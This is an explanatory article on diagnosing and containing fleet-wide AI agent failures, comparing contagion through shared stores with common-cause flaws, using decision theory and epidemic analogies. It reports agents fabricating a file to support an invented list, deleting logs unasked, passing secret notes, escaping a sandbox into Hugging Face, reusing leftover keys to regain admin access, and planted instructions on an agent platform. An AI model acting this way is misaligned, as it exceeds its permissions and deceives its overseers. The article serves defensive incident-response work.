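# How diagnosing contagion or common cause changes incident response for fleets of AI agents

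## Two causes of the same fleet-wide failure, and the response to each

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning a step, acting through software tools and using the result to plan the next step. Companies often run many copies of one agent at once, and sometimes many of them misbehave at the same time. Incident response is the work of stopping such a failure, repairing the system and bringing it back into use. The right repair depends on why so many copies failed. The behaviour may have passed from copy to copy, or a shared cause may have triggered it in each copy separately.

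In a hypothetical case, a software company runs 1,000 copies of a coding agent, each fixing a different bug. One afternoon, without being asked, the copies begin deleting test logs, the files that record which tests passed and which failed. By four o'clock several hundred have done it, and the engineers can no longer tell which of the day's fixes work.

The 1,000 copies make up a fleet, which is many running copies of one AI agent, or of a few closely related ones, under one operator. Each running copy is an instance, with its own task and its own context (the text currently in the model's input). The company has also given its agents a notes database, where any instance can save a tip and any other can look it up. This database is a shared store, as is any other place that several instances can write to and read from, such as a cache, code repository or wiki. "Channel" is a wider term for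 any route, intended or not, by which one instance's output reaches another, which could be a chat message or a file name in a common folder.

Now suppose one instance ran short of disk space at noon, deleted its logs and saved a note that read "Project convention: delete test logs before closing a ticket." Other instances looked up the project's conventions, found the note and followed it. This is contagion, in which an instance misbehaves because of something another instance wrote, sent or left behind.

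Or suppose there was no such note. On Monday the company installed a new version of the model, which tends to delete logs when the disk is nearly full. At two o'clock on Tuesday, every instance received a disk-space warning. This failure has a common cause, meaning that the instances misbehave separately because each has the same flaw or meets the same trigger. A trigger is whatever sets off the behaviour, such as an input, a task, a date, a tool fault or an update, and here it is the warning.

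Contagion can spread through a shared file, without any messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. An agent running Claude Sonnet, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a fitting name in the shared file system. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

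### The steps of a response

Security teams' usual incident routine also applies to agents: detect the problem, contain it, remove the cause, recover, and review what happened. The standard American guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines containment as preventing the incident from expanding. Removing the cause, or eradication, includes deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the weakness that allowed the incident. Recovery means restoring normal operation and confirming that it is normal. NIST recommends reviewing the incident throughout the response, and fixing root causes before putting restored systems back into production. A wrong explanation of the coding fleet's failure is harmful because it can lead the team to restore the agents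 without fixing the root cause.

### What each response stops

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, adapts this routine to AI systems. It groups containment measures by type of system: resetting the memory of a model that has one, quarantining the data source of a system that retrieves documents, and disabling an agent's tools. It groups measures for removing the cause by level: removing poisoned data, rolling the model back to a secure version, and updating the prompts. These measures are useful, but the framework does not address what happens when a team with the wrong explanation acts on one component while the cause is in another.

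Isolating a store or channel stops instances from reading it or writing to it, without deleting its contents. Purging a store deletes the suspect contents. A rollback returns the model, the prompt or the surrounding software to an earlier version. A patch corrects the behaviour without reverting to an earlier version, for instance through a new prompt, a filter or more training. The table applies these responses to the log-deleting fleet. Most of its entries are deduced from how such a fleet works rather than measured.

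| Response | What it stops under contagion | What it stops under a common cause | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the store | Further instances can no longer pick up the note. Those that have read it keep it in their context until they restart. | Nothing, unless the trigger itself sits in the store. | Agents lose every useful note for as long as the isolation lasts. |
| Purge the store | The source of the behaviour, if the purge also reaches copies and summaries of the note. | Nothing for long. The instances write similar notes again. | Good notes may go with the bad. So does evidence, unless the team first takes a snapshot (a copy of the store as it stood at that moment). |
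| Revoke shared credentials | Deletions and writes to the store that need those credentials. The note stays. | Deletions that need those credentials. The flaw and the trigger stay. | Healthy instances lose access too, as does any other service on the same account. |
| Roll back the model | Little. The earlier version reads the same note. | The behaviour, if the flaw arrived with the newer version. | The company loses whatever the newer version did better, security fixes included. |
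| Patch the model, prompt or surrounding software | Instances may no longer act on the note, but it stays in the store. | The behaviour, if the patch changes the part that is at fault. | Writing and testing take time, and a patch can bring faults of its own. |
| Withdraw the trigger | A new first case. The existing note goes on spreading. | The behaviour, at once. The flaw remains for the next trigger of the kind. | The company loses the use of the task, tool or message that it withdraws. |
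| Halt the fleet | Everything, until the restart. Restarted instances can read the note again. | Everything, until the restart. The flaw is still there. | All work stops, and unfinished tasks may leave files half changed. |

Halting the fleet and revoking credentials limit the damage from either contagion or a common cause, but repair neither. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update their own memory and skills, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that blocking one harmful action is only containment, and that the stored item behind it can still resurface in a later task. Agents can also launch sub-agents, and Reid and colleagues warn that these may keep running after someone stops the agent that launched them. A proper halt therefore passes the stop order on to every sub-agent.

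The purge in the table works only if the engineers also remove content derived from the original note. If an instance condensed Tuesday's notes into a weekly digest before the engineers stepped in, deleting the original note leaves the instruction in the digest. To find all such content, the engineers need provenance, the record of which instance or source produced a piece of stored content and what other content derives from it. Chen and colleagues point out that without this record, a team can only confirm that it has dealt with the copies it happened to find. Copies can also remain in agents' private memory. In the AI Village, both the agents' own persistent memory and the shared file sustained the belief in the list.

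### Purging the store when the model is at fault

Suppose the fault lies in Monday's model, but the engineers think it spread through the notes. This is an easy mistake to make because each instance saved a note about deleting its logs after it had done so. By four o'clock the store holds several hundred notes that recommend deleting logs, and the engineers purge them.

The deletions stop because the logs are gone and the disk has room again, which makes it look as if the purge worked. New logs pile up overnight. On Wednesday the disk-space warning goes out again, and the instances, still running the same model, delete their logs and rewrite the notes. The model's flaw produced the notes, so a second purge will fail too, and with each round the company loses more of its useful notes and another day's test results. Rolling back or patching the model would have ended the deletions. Withdrawing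 the warning would also have worked, as long as nothing else led the model to the same conclusion about its logs.

### Rolling back the model when the store is at fault

Now suppose one instance wrote the false convention at noon and the rest followed it. The engineers blame Monday's model, since it is the last thing that changed. They roll back to the previous version and restart all 1,000 instances.

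No logs are deleted for the first half hour, because the restarted instances have empty contexts and are still working through their tickets. Then they look up the project's conventions, find the note, and delete the logs. The earlier version follows such conventions just as the newer one did, as the company wants it to. If the engineers go back another version or pay for a round of training, the same thing happens. Restoring the store from a backup does not help either if the backup was made after noon on Tuesday. NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and this applies to a notes database as much as to a server.

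*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in a three-agent financial-reporting system. Someone uploads a document written to look like a compliance policy to the agents' shared store, and customer identifiers begin to appear in reports to the board. The company retrains the model and the violation stops, but it returns one reporting cycle later because the agents still retrieve the document.

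That story is only an illustration, but there are measurements behind it. The team tried 65 such documents on five open models from three model families and scored the effect on a scale where 1 means a document swayed all three agents. The models' averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, so replacing the most susceptible model with the least susceptible would have removed only about a quarter of the effect. The models are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

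An outsider wrote those documents, so they are, strictly speaking, a trigger in a shared store rather than contagion. This makes no difference to the rollback, because the text is still in the store when the replacement model starts reading. Chen and colleagues warn of the same error, in which operators retrain a model when they should quarantine its memory. Their main evidence for the memory case is the work of Ahad and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent support.

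### Common causes outside the weights

The common cause discussed so far is a flaw in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But the flaw can also be in anything else that every instance uses, in which case the remedy is to change that component rather than the model.

The company may have added "leave the workspace tidy" to the prompt, the standing instructions that every instance receives. If so, removing the line ends the deletions. The cause may instead be in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits. Suppose a harness update cuts long texts short and so drops the rule about keeping logs, which was at the very end of the project's guidelines. The team should then roll back the harness. A broken tool can have the same effect. If the disk monitor reports a full disk when half of it is free, every instance deletes files to make room.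 In all these cases, an earlier model would receive the same bad input. A company that ships model, prompt and harness as one release can roll back the whole release, which may fix the problem even if nobody knows which layer caused it. But the rollback also removes the good changes in the other layers.

A less obvious candidate for the common cause is an impossible task. If a ticket requires an empty failure log and nobody can fix the bug, deleting the log is the only way to do what the ticket literally says, and another model may well find it too. Kim and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Because this finding concerns answers rather than actions, it only weakly suggests that a different supplier's model would also delete the logs. The remedy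 is to correct or withdraw the ticket.

The last layer is the outside world. The instances may all open the same page of online documentation, and that page may contain text aimed at AI agents. Such text is common in some places. Reid and colleagues report that a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts. The platform also let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after someone had vetted it. The company can respond by blocking the page or by stripping anything that looks like an instruction from what its agents fetch. If the instances can edit the page, it is a shared store, and contagion can spread through it.

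### Both causes at once

The two causes can also act together. Instances with the same model and prompt are about equally easy to persuade, so a note that sways one will probably sway most of the others. Their shared susceptibility is a common cause, and the spread of the note is contagion. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models for this reason, but they concede that the false list spread in the AI Village even though the group was already mixed. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes both causes in a real fleet, where agents faced impossible tasks and also left notes for one another in a repository.

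A failure that starts from a common cause can also go on to spread by contagion. In the fleet where Monday's model is at fault, even if the engineers correctly roll the model back, the store still holds several hundred notes that recommend deleting logs. The earlier version never deleted logs unprompted, but it reads these notes when it looks up the project's conventions, and then starts deleting logs. The engineers therefore have to isolate the store before they restart the fleet, and purge the notes before they reconnect the store.

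## Decision theory: when to act before the cause is known

The engineers of the log-deleting fleet must choose a response before they know what caused the failure. Decision theory treats this as a problem of expected loss. The team estimates what each response would cost under each explanation, weights each cost by the explanation's probability, and picks the response with the lowest weighted average. The dollar figures for the fleet are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

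Let p be the team's estimate of the probability that the failure is contagion through the notes database. To keep the arithmetic simple, the only other possibility is a flaw in Monday's model, with probability 1 − p. Purging the database costs $40,000, mostly in useful notes that go with the bad ones, and rolling back the model costs $60,000. Doing both costs $100,000 and works in either case. If the team applies only one fix and it is the wrong one, the deletions go on until someone notices, which adds $200,000 of harm. In thousands of dollars, the losses are:

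| Response | Loss under contagion | Loss under a common cause | Expected loss | Expected loss at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge alone | 40 | 240 | 240 − 200p | 140 |
| Roll back alone | 260 | 60 | 60 + 200p | 160 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Purging alone is better than doing both when 240 − 200p is below 100, which means p is above 0.7. Rolling back alone is better than doing both when 60 + 200p is below 100, which means p is below 0.2. Between these values, the team should do both, even if it thinks contagion is the more likely cause. At p = 0.6, for example, skipping the rollback saves 60 but leaves a 40% chance of losing 200, an average loss of 80.

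Each threshold is the cost of the second fix divided by the harm it might prevent. A rollback costs 60 and might prevent 200 of harm, so it is worth adding to a purge once the chance of a common cause exceeds 60/200, or 0.3. If a wrong fix caused 1,000 of harm instead of 200, the team would need p above 0.94 to purge alone and below 0.04 to roll back alone. If it caused less than 100, doing both would never have the lowest expected cost. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies an older rule of the same form, Chow's "reject option", to AI systems that must either act or escalate. The right threshold is the ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss, so operators need to be able to move it as the stakes rise.

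Doing both stops the deletions but leaves the cause unknown, so the team does not know whether it can safely bring back the newer model or the old notes. If that uncertainty adds 30 to the cost of doing both, the total is 130, and the thresholds move to 0.55 and 0.35. If it adds 50, the middle band disappears and one fix alone is always at least as good as doing both.

Acting on the most probable explanation can be the wrong choice when some mistakes are worse than others. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) compared four ways of culling livestock to control foot-and-mouth disease, under three models of how far the disease spreads between British farms. Culling infected farms and their dangerous contacts was cheapest, or tied for cheapest, under two of the models. But under the third, it cost £739 million more than a wider cull that included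 neighbouring farms. With the models weighted equally, the wider cull had the lower expected cost, at £541 million against £726 million.

### What a diagnosis is worth

Suppose the team could learn the cause for certain before acting. At p = 0.5, it would purge half the time, at a cost of $40,000, and roll back the other half, at a cost of $60,000, for an average of $50,000. Without the diagnosis, its best choice is to do both, for $100,000. The diagnosis is therefore worth the difference, $50,000. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information, and no real investigation can be worth more. In the foot-and-mouth case, Shea and colleagues estimated this value at £61.2 million with equal weights, or 11.3% of the expected cost. It fell to £45.9 million when they gave more weight to the pattern seen in Britain's 2001 outbreak.

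The value of the diagnosis peaks at 54 when p is 0.7. The peak is above p = 0.5, where the team is least certain, because under contagion the diagnosis spares the team the rollback, the more expensive of the two fixes. The value then falls to 18 at p = 0.9 and 9 at p = 0.95, because the team would probably have chosen the right fix without the diagnosis.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) derives a similar result for a single AI agent whose plan has broken. In the paper's model, repairing the plan is best if the damage is below a threshold depth, and starting again may be better if it is deeper. Measuring the damage first is useful only if it could fall on either side of the threshold, because otherwise the measurement cannot change the decision. Tewari concludes that operators whose fleets face predictably deep damage lose nothing by always replanning, provided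 that a new plan is better than giving up. By the same logic, an operator whose fleet has no shared store or other channel between agents would gain little from investigating contagion.

An investigation also costs money, so it is worthwhile only when the team is unsure enough about the cause. If a conclusive diagnosis costs 20, the team should buy it when p is between about 0.09 and 0.89, and otherwise apply the likelier fix at once. Medicine has used this kind of rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the patient's probability is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the higher one, and tests if it is in between.

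### How long the team can wait

The fleet keeps deleting logs while the team investigates. If the deletions cause a steady 10 units of harm an hour and a diagnosis is worth 50 units, the team can justify waiting up to five hours for it. If the diagnosis takes longer, the team would have done better to apply both fixes at the start.

Under contagion, the harm can grow. Suppose it starts at 10 an hour and doubles every hour under contagion, but stays at 10 an hour under a common cause. After t hours the total harm is 10 × (2^t − 1)/ln 2 under contagion and 10t under a common cause. At p = 0.5, the expected total reaches 50, the value of the information, after about 2.6 hours. A team that took the full five hours would incur an expected harm of about 249. Growth also raises the loss from a mistaken rollback above the 200 in the table, which is another reason to deal with the store early.

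The team can also pause the whole fleet while it investigates. If a pause stops the harm and costs 12 an hour in lost work, the team has about 4.2 hours to find the cause. If the harm is steady at 10 an hour, pausing costs more than it saves. If the harm may be doubling, letting the fleet run is cheaper only for the first half hour or so, while the expected harm is still below 12 an hour. Pausing at once costs only about $500 more than pausing at the ideal moment, so a team that suspects contagion has little reason to delay.

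These calculations assume that the pause is safe and the alarm is real. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates how many false alarms a stop-and-reset rule can raise before it does worse than never intervening, when it supervises vision-language-action models, which control robots. The break-even rate is the loss avoided by stopping real failures early, divided by the extra loss from a false alarm, which includes the reset and the new attempt.

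Waiting can be better than acting immediately, even during an outbreak. *Control fast or control smart* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2018) simulated a disease among 1,000 farms, in which the authorities could run only one vaccination campaign. The average cost was lowest when they waited 40 days. By then, some outbreaks had died out by themselves, and in the others the authorities had learned how fast the disease spread and could vaccinate the right number of farms.

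Fleet operators should be careful about applying this result. In the study, vaccinating a farm cost 80% as much as losing it, which favours waiting. False content in a shared store, such as the AI Village's contact list, may not die out on its own. Thompson and colleagues expect immediate control to be best when uncertainty resolves slowly relative to the outbreak's spread.

An answer that comes late can also lose much of its value. In the foot-and-mouth case, Shea and colleagues tested a plan that could change strategy once, a month into the outbreak. It recovered about 33% of the value of perfect information with equal weights, and less than 2% with more weight on the 2001 pattern. In their measles model, a campaign that could change its target age group after 15 to 60 days recovered 90 to 100%.

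*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the same trade-off for pausing AI development. Safety research during a pause removes some future hazard, but the hazard from existing systems continues in the meantime. Doing the research early protects more of the development that follows, but stronger models can make later research more productive.

### What the figures leave out

Real diagnoses can be wrong. Suppose p is 0.5 and the team has a test that is right 90% of the time under either cause. If the result is contagion, p rises to 0.9 and purging alone has an expected loss of 60. If the result is a common cause, p falls to 0.1 and rolling back alone has an expected loss of 80. The average is 70, so the test is worth 30. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth only 10. A test that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because no other choice has a lower expected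 loss than doing both after either result.

Many tests also give a graded result, such as the share of misbehaving instances that had read the note. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the classic medical thresholds lead doctors to test too little because they treat every test as a yes-or-no result with a fixed accuracy. The best cut-off for a graded test depends on how probable the disease was before the test. A fleet's engineers should likewise require stronger evidence for a cause they thought unlikely.

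Even with an accurate alarm, responders still have to judge whether a restart would help. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, study monitors that predict when an AI agent will fail and then restart it. They show mathematically that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how likely the fresh attempt is to succeed. In the fleet, correctly flagging every log-deleting instance does not help if the replacement reads the same note.

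Jain and Vedam also prove that two agents with identical histories can need opposite treatment, because one may be a step from finishing while the other belongs to a type that succeeds at once or never. In their audit of 130 coding-agent runs, none of the 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing gave enough evidence to certify either choice. The number of misbehaving instances may not distinguish contagion from a common cause either, since both can produce several hundred by the same time.

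Some operators may leave the decision to an AI responder. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four early-2026 models, each on 40 simulated security incidents. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also acted against harmless targets. GPT-5.2 typically acted at the fourth step and made at least one wrong containment move in 82.5% of the incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the tenth step and made at least one wrong move in 45%, though it contained nothing in more than a third of the incidents.

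Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible harm. In an expected-loss table, a 1% chance of losing 10,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 100, even if the first would end the company. In simulations by Thompson and colleagues, the strategy with the lowest average cost was more likely than the alternatives to produce very expensive outbreaks, and they suggest policymakers may prefer a different objective.

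One remedy is to add a separate limit on serious harm. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes this for agents about to act on a memory. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is below one limit and the probability of a large loss is below another. An incident team could rule out every response with, for example, more than a 1% chance of destroying customer data, then choose the remaining response with the lowest expected loss.

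Such a limit will often favour a pause, but a pause can also do irreversible damage. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) points out that abruptly shutting down a process plant can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could do similar damage. Perez therefore wants rules for stopping AI to account for the risk of stopping too much as well as too little.

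The fleet's figures also assume that agents do not react to the response. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic failures into accidental ones, which end once someone breaks the connections that sustain them, and adversarial ones, in which the system adapts to the response. The log-deleting fleet's failure is accidental. If its agents were trying to keep the behaviour going, isolating the notes database might only move their messages to another channel. Perez adds that such a system can corrupt the evidence used to decide when to stop. That would make the team's estimate of p less reliable and a broad response, such as a full halt, more attractive. Gruetzemacher warns against lifting containment before removing the threat, because the incident would then return to its starting point.

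Finally, a fix can destroy the evidence for the diagnosis. If the team purges the notes without taking a snapshot and the deletions continue, it has lost both the notes and the best record of where they came from. The loss from purging then exceeds 40, because the team can no longer learn from that evidence. Isolating the store preserves it.

### A response that is also a test

The team can start to act before it finishes diagnosing. *Anticipating future learning affects current control decisions* (Atkins, Jewell and colleagues, 2020) simulated an epidemic in which the authorities did not know how well their vaccine worked and could find out only by vaccinating people and checking the results. A planner who ignored this opportunity to learn chose not to vaccinate, because a full campaign looked too expensive on average, and so never got evidence that could change the decision. A planner who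 counts the value of early results may start vaccinating at once, knowing that the campaign can stop if the vaccine works badly.

The engineers can apply this idea by splitting the fleet at random. They isolate the store for one group, roll back the model for another, and compare the two. It helps to add a group with both fixes and a group with neither. Every instance has to restart with an empty context, or those that have already read the note will carry it into the test. Random assignment matters because instances with similar tasks may meet the same trigger, and a hand-picked group could contain too many or too few of them. The likely results are:

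| Explanation | Neither fix | Store isolated | Model rolled back | Both fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion through the store | Deletions continue | Stop | Continue | Stop |
| Flaw in the new model | Continue | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| Flaw in the new model, plus notes that sway the old one too | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| Notes that sway only the new model | Continue | Stop | Stop | Stop |
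| Fault elsewhere, such as the prompt, harness or a tool | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| The trigger has gone | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The last row is the reason for leaving one group unchanged. In the earlier example, where the purge only seemed to work, the engineers would have seen the deletions stop in that group too.

The drawback is that harm continues in the unchanged group and in every group that gets the wrong fix. Suppose each of the four groups has 50 instances, the other 800 are paused, and each misbehaving instance does $10 of harm an hour. If the cause is the store alone or the model alone, two of the groups go on deleting logs, which costs $1,000 an hour. The pause costs another $9,600 an hour. The total of $10,600 is less than the $12,000 an hour for pausing every instance, because 200 are still working. The test pays for itself if it identifies the cause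 within about 4.7 hours. Letting the deletions continue is acceptable for test logs that the company can produce again. It would be reckless if the instances were deleting customer data, and the team should then run the groups on copies of the data, cut off from real systems.

The test gives an answer faster when the behaviour is more common. If most untreated instances delete their logs within an hour, groups of 50 are more than enough. If only one in a hundred does so each hour, the team needs about 300 instance-hours for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. A group of 50 would take six hours, which is too long.

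The choice of fix also affects how soon responders can identify the cause. *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) studies how to choose interventions that reveal a change in a system sooner. The shortest possible delay is inversely proportional to how much the data differ before and after the change. It grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. For the fleet, this suggests starting with the fixes whose results would differ most between the two explanations. Revoking credentials would be a poor choice because it stops the deletions under both.

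An adaptive response can also allow a rare disaster. In the simulated animal disease outbreaks of *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs*, the choice between fixed and adaptive strategies mattered only in the largest 2.5% of outbreaks that spread beyond one site. In those, adapting occasionally allowed a much larger outbreak, which outweighed its benefits. A fleet operator can limit this risk by keeping the groups small, leaving the other instances paused, and setting a time to apply both fixes whatever the results.

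The test's main weakness is that the groups may still influence one another. Suppose the cause is contagion, but all four groups work in the same code repository. An instance in the unchanged group reads the note and copies the convention into a project file, where instances in the isolated groups find it. All four groups then keep deleting logs, and the engineers conclude that the fault is in the prompt or a tool. If the groups also share a disk, the unchanged group may delete enough logs to stop the disk-space warnings for everyone, so that every fix appears to work. Each group therefore needs its own copy of the store, its own branch of the repository and its own disk space. If the engineers cannot separate the groups this fully, they should not take deletions in the isolated groups as evidence against contagion.

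## Established practice: control first or investigate first

Teams rarely have time to work out expected losses during an incident, so they follow standing rules that health agencies, security teams and AI developers have written based on earlier incidents. These rules reflect the judgement of experienced people, not measurements of how well a response works on a fleet of AI agents, and some are decades older than such fleets. But the people who wrote them also had to choose between acting at once and finding out more, and they did not all choose the same way.

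### What health officials need to know before they act

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) teaches investigators to decide according to what they already know. CDC's *Principles of Epidemiology*, a training course from 1992, separates the identity of the germ or toxin from its source and mode of transmission, meaning where it comes from and how it reaches people. The course then ranks control measures and further investigation for each combination:

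| | Source and transmission known | Source and transmission unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Germ or toxin known | Control has top priority, investigation a lower one | Investigation has top priority, control a lower one |
| Germ or toxin unknown | Both have top priority | Investigation has top priority, control a lower one |

Officials can start control measures once they know the source of an illness, even if they do not know what in it is making people ill. In 1989 a doctor in New Mexico phoned a consultant in Minnesota, and they realised they had seen three patients between them with the same very unusual illness, later named eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. All three took L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement. The doctor called the state health department, and officials soon had the product withdrawn across the country and warned people not to take what they had at home. They investigated for much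 longer before they knew which contaminant was responsible and how it had got in.

For the log-deleting fleet, the choice between contagion and a common cause is a question about source and transmission. If instances with access to the notes database are deleting logs and otherwise identical instances without access are not, engineers can isolate the database at once and look for the offending note later. If the deletions occur only under Monday's model, they can roll it back before they know which part of its training went wrong. If they have neither comparison, the right-hand column describes their situation, and the CDC course puts investigation first.

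That advice transfers poorly to fleets. Health officials need to know the source because most of their measures are specific to it, and they cannot stop a whole city while they look for it. A fleet's operator can pause all 1,000 instances, which stops the deletions whatever the source. The ranking also includes no estimate of how many cases following it prevents, so an operator cannot use it to judge how much a pause would help.

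Investigation comes first when there is nothing left to control. *Defining Field Epidemiology* (Goodman, Buehler and Mott), the first chapter of the CDC's field manual, uses a 1976 outbreak to show why field epidemiology exists. On 2 August a nurse in Philadelphia told the CDC about two cases of severe respiratory illness among people who had attended an American Legion convention. Officials learned that 18 attendees had already died, and by the evening they had found another 71 cases. The convention had ended nine days earlier, so closing it could not protect anyone. Officials began a huge investigation, which led to the discovery of the bacterium *Legionella*. The CDC course likewise advises that when an outbreak is almost over, the aim shifts to preventing the next one. If a fleet of agents has already deleted all the logs it can, pausing it gains little, and the engineers' time is better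 spent on finding the cause.

The chapter partly adapts *The Epidemiologic Field Investigation* (1990), an older commentary by Goodman, Buehler and Koplan on how field investigations differ from studies planned in advance. Researchers can always ask what more data would show, but field investigators have to decide when the findings are good enough to act on, or else act early and revise the measures later. Even a short delay can have serious consequences. In 1975, during a large outbreak of *E. coli* at Crater Lake National Park in Oregon, officials waited one day to start control measures so that they could collect firmer data, and the delay led to a Congressional hearing and accusations of a cover-up. The chapter gives no figure for how many people the delay made ill, so the case is evidence only of the political consequences of waiting.

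CDC's *Lesson 6*, from a later edition of the course, tells investigators to confirm that cases have really risen, because a change in reporting can look like an outbreak. The same check could save a fleet's engineers from a wrong diagnosis. If the company installed a better monitor on the same Monday as the new model, the monitor may have revealed deletions that had been going on for weeks, and rolling back the model would not stop them.

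The other check is that the definition of a case must not include the suspected cause. If the engineers count only instances that read the note and then deleted their logs, every case will have read the note, and contagion will look certain. They should count every instance that deleted logs without being asked, then compare the rates among instances that did and did not read the note.

### NIST's criteria for containment

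The most detailed official rules for computing are in NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US standards institute published in 2012. It lists six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

- the potential damage to resources, or their theft
- the need to preserve evidence
- the effect on services that people rely on
- the time and resources that the strategy needs
- how fully the strategy would contain the incident
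- how long the measure will last, from an emergency workaround of four hours to a permanent solution.

This list does not include the team's confidence in its diagnosis. To handle differences in cause, NIST tells organisations to prepare a separate containment strategy for each major type of incident. Malware that arrives by email, for example, needs different containment from a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. This works when responders can recognise the type quickly. But contagion and a common cause may look alike for hours, so an operator needs a plan for each and a third for the time before it can tell them apart.

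The six criteria help the operator choose that plan. Isolating the notes database takes minutes, keeps the evidence and is easy to reverse, but it doesn't contain the failure if the model is at fault. Pausing the fleet contains both kinds of failure and does badly only on service availability. An operator whose agents fix bugs can probably accept a pause of a few hours, but one whose agents answer emergency calls may have to isolate the database and keep the agents running.

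NIST warns against delaying containment in order to watch an intruder, who may use the time to gain wider access or reach other systems. An organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may also be liable if the intruder attacks someone else from its machines. But containment can also cause damage. NIST's example is a malicious program that contacts another machine at regular intervals. When responders disconnect the infected computer, the contact fails and the program overwrites or encrypts the whole disk.

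AI agents can also react badly to losing a connection, even if they weren't designed to be malicious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that the models had increasingly learned during training to probe and exploit their surroundings, especially when tools or internet access they expected were missing. Cutting a running agent off from its notes could create the same conditions. It is safer to pause the instances first, then isolate the store that holds their notes, and tell them on restart that the store is unavailable and to work without it.

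In 2025 NIST replaced the 2012 guide with a version by Nelson and colleagues, which is the source of the definition of containment given earlier. The 2025 version leaves out most of the practical instructions because the details now change too often and differ too much between organisations. According to the guide, incidents were relatively rare in 2012 and teams usually recovered within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

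The new guide still suggests that teams set criteria in advance, including the type of incident and the duration of each measure. It advises them to choose between control and investigation by balancing quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly, but lets them decide how much weight to give each. It warns more firmly that if responders do not look properly for other affected systems, the incident can continue on those systems indefinitely without anyone noticing. The log-deleting fleet's engineers should therefore check whether another team's agents also use the notes database.

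### Restoring service before finding the cause

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, usually restore service before they look for the root cause of a failure. If a service fails soon after an update, they roll the update back and check that the service works. Rolling back first makes sense because recent changes cause many outages, the previous version was working before the update, and a rollback that does not help is usually easy to undo. The engineers can also study the faulty version afterwards, when customers are no longer waiting for a fix.

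A rollback normally restores the program but not the data the program has written, which is why the false note in the earlier example survived the rollback. The rollback-first rule therefore suits a common cause that arrived with a release, but it can fail to stop contagion.

The rule also assumes that rolling back has few downsides. With the invented figures used earlier, rolling back and doing nothing else is the best choice only if the team is more than 80% sure that the model is at fault. An engineer who has seen nine out of ten outages follow a release could reasonably start with that much confidence. Operators of agent fleets do not yet have a comparable record.

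### The case against early removal

Security specialists have long warned about the opposite error, cleaning up too soon. In a joint advisory summarised by the British trade magazine Professional Security, the cyber security agencies of the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada observe that system owners are often tempted to act immediately, and that some of these well-meant actions backfire. One common mistake is to start repairs before responders have protected and recovered the data.

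TechTarget reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, gives two reasons against early repairs: they can destroy short-lived evidence, such as the contents of a computer's memory, and they can alert the intruder, who may change methods and stay in the network. An intruder may also have several footholds, such as hidden accounts or stolen keys, and a team that removes only the first one it finds leaves the others in place.

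The argument about footholds applies to fleets even if no agent is trying to evade anyone. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a server's cache, and used it to regain administrator access. They could do this without knowing about the earlier response, because the key material was still readable. In the log-deleting fleet, a weekly digest that repeats the false convention is also a foothold, and the engineers need to find it before they can call the store clean.

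The argument against alerting the intruder is weaker here. The fleet's agents are following what they take to be a project rule, so they will not start hiding their notes if an engineer notices them. The team gains nothing by keeping quiet, so it can isolate the store immediately and delay only the purge. This avoids the slow containment that NIST warns about and protects the data before repairs begin, as the joint advisory recommends. If agents did adapt to being watched, isolating the store would alert them, and the team would have to choose between stopping the harm and learning how far it had spread.

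### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

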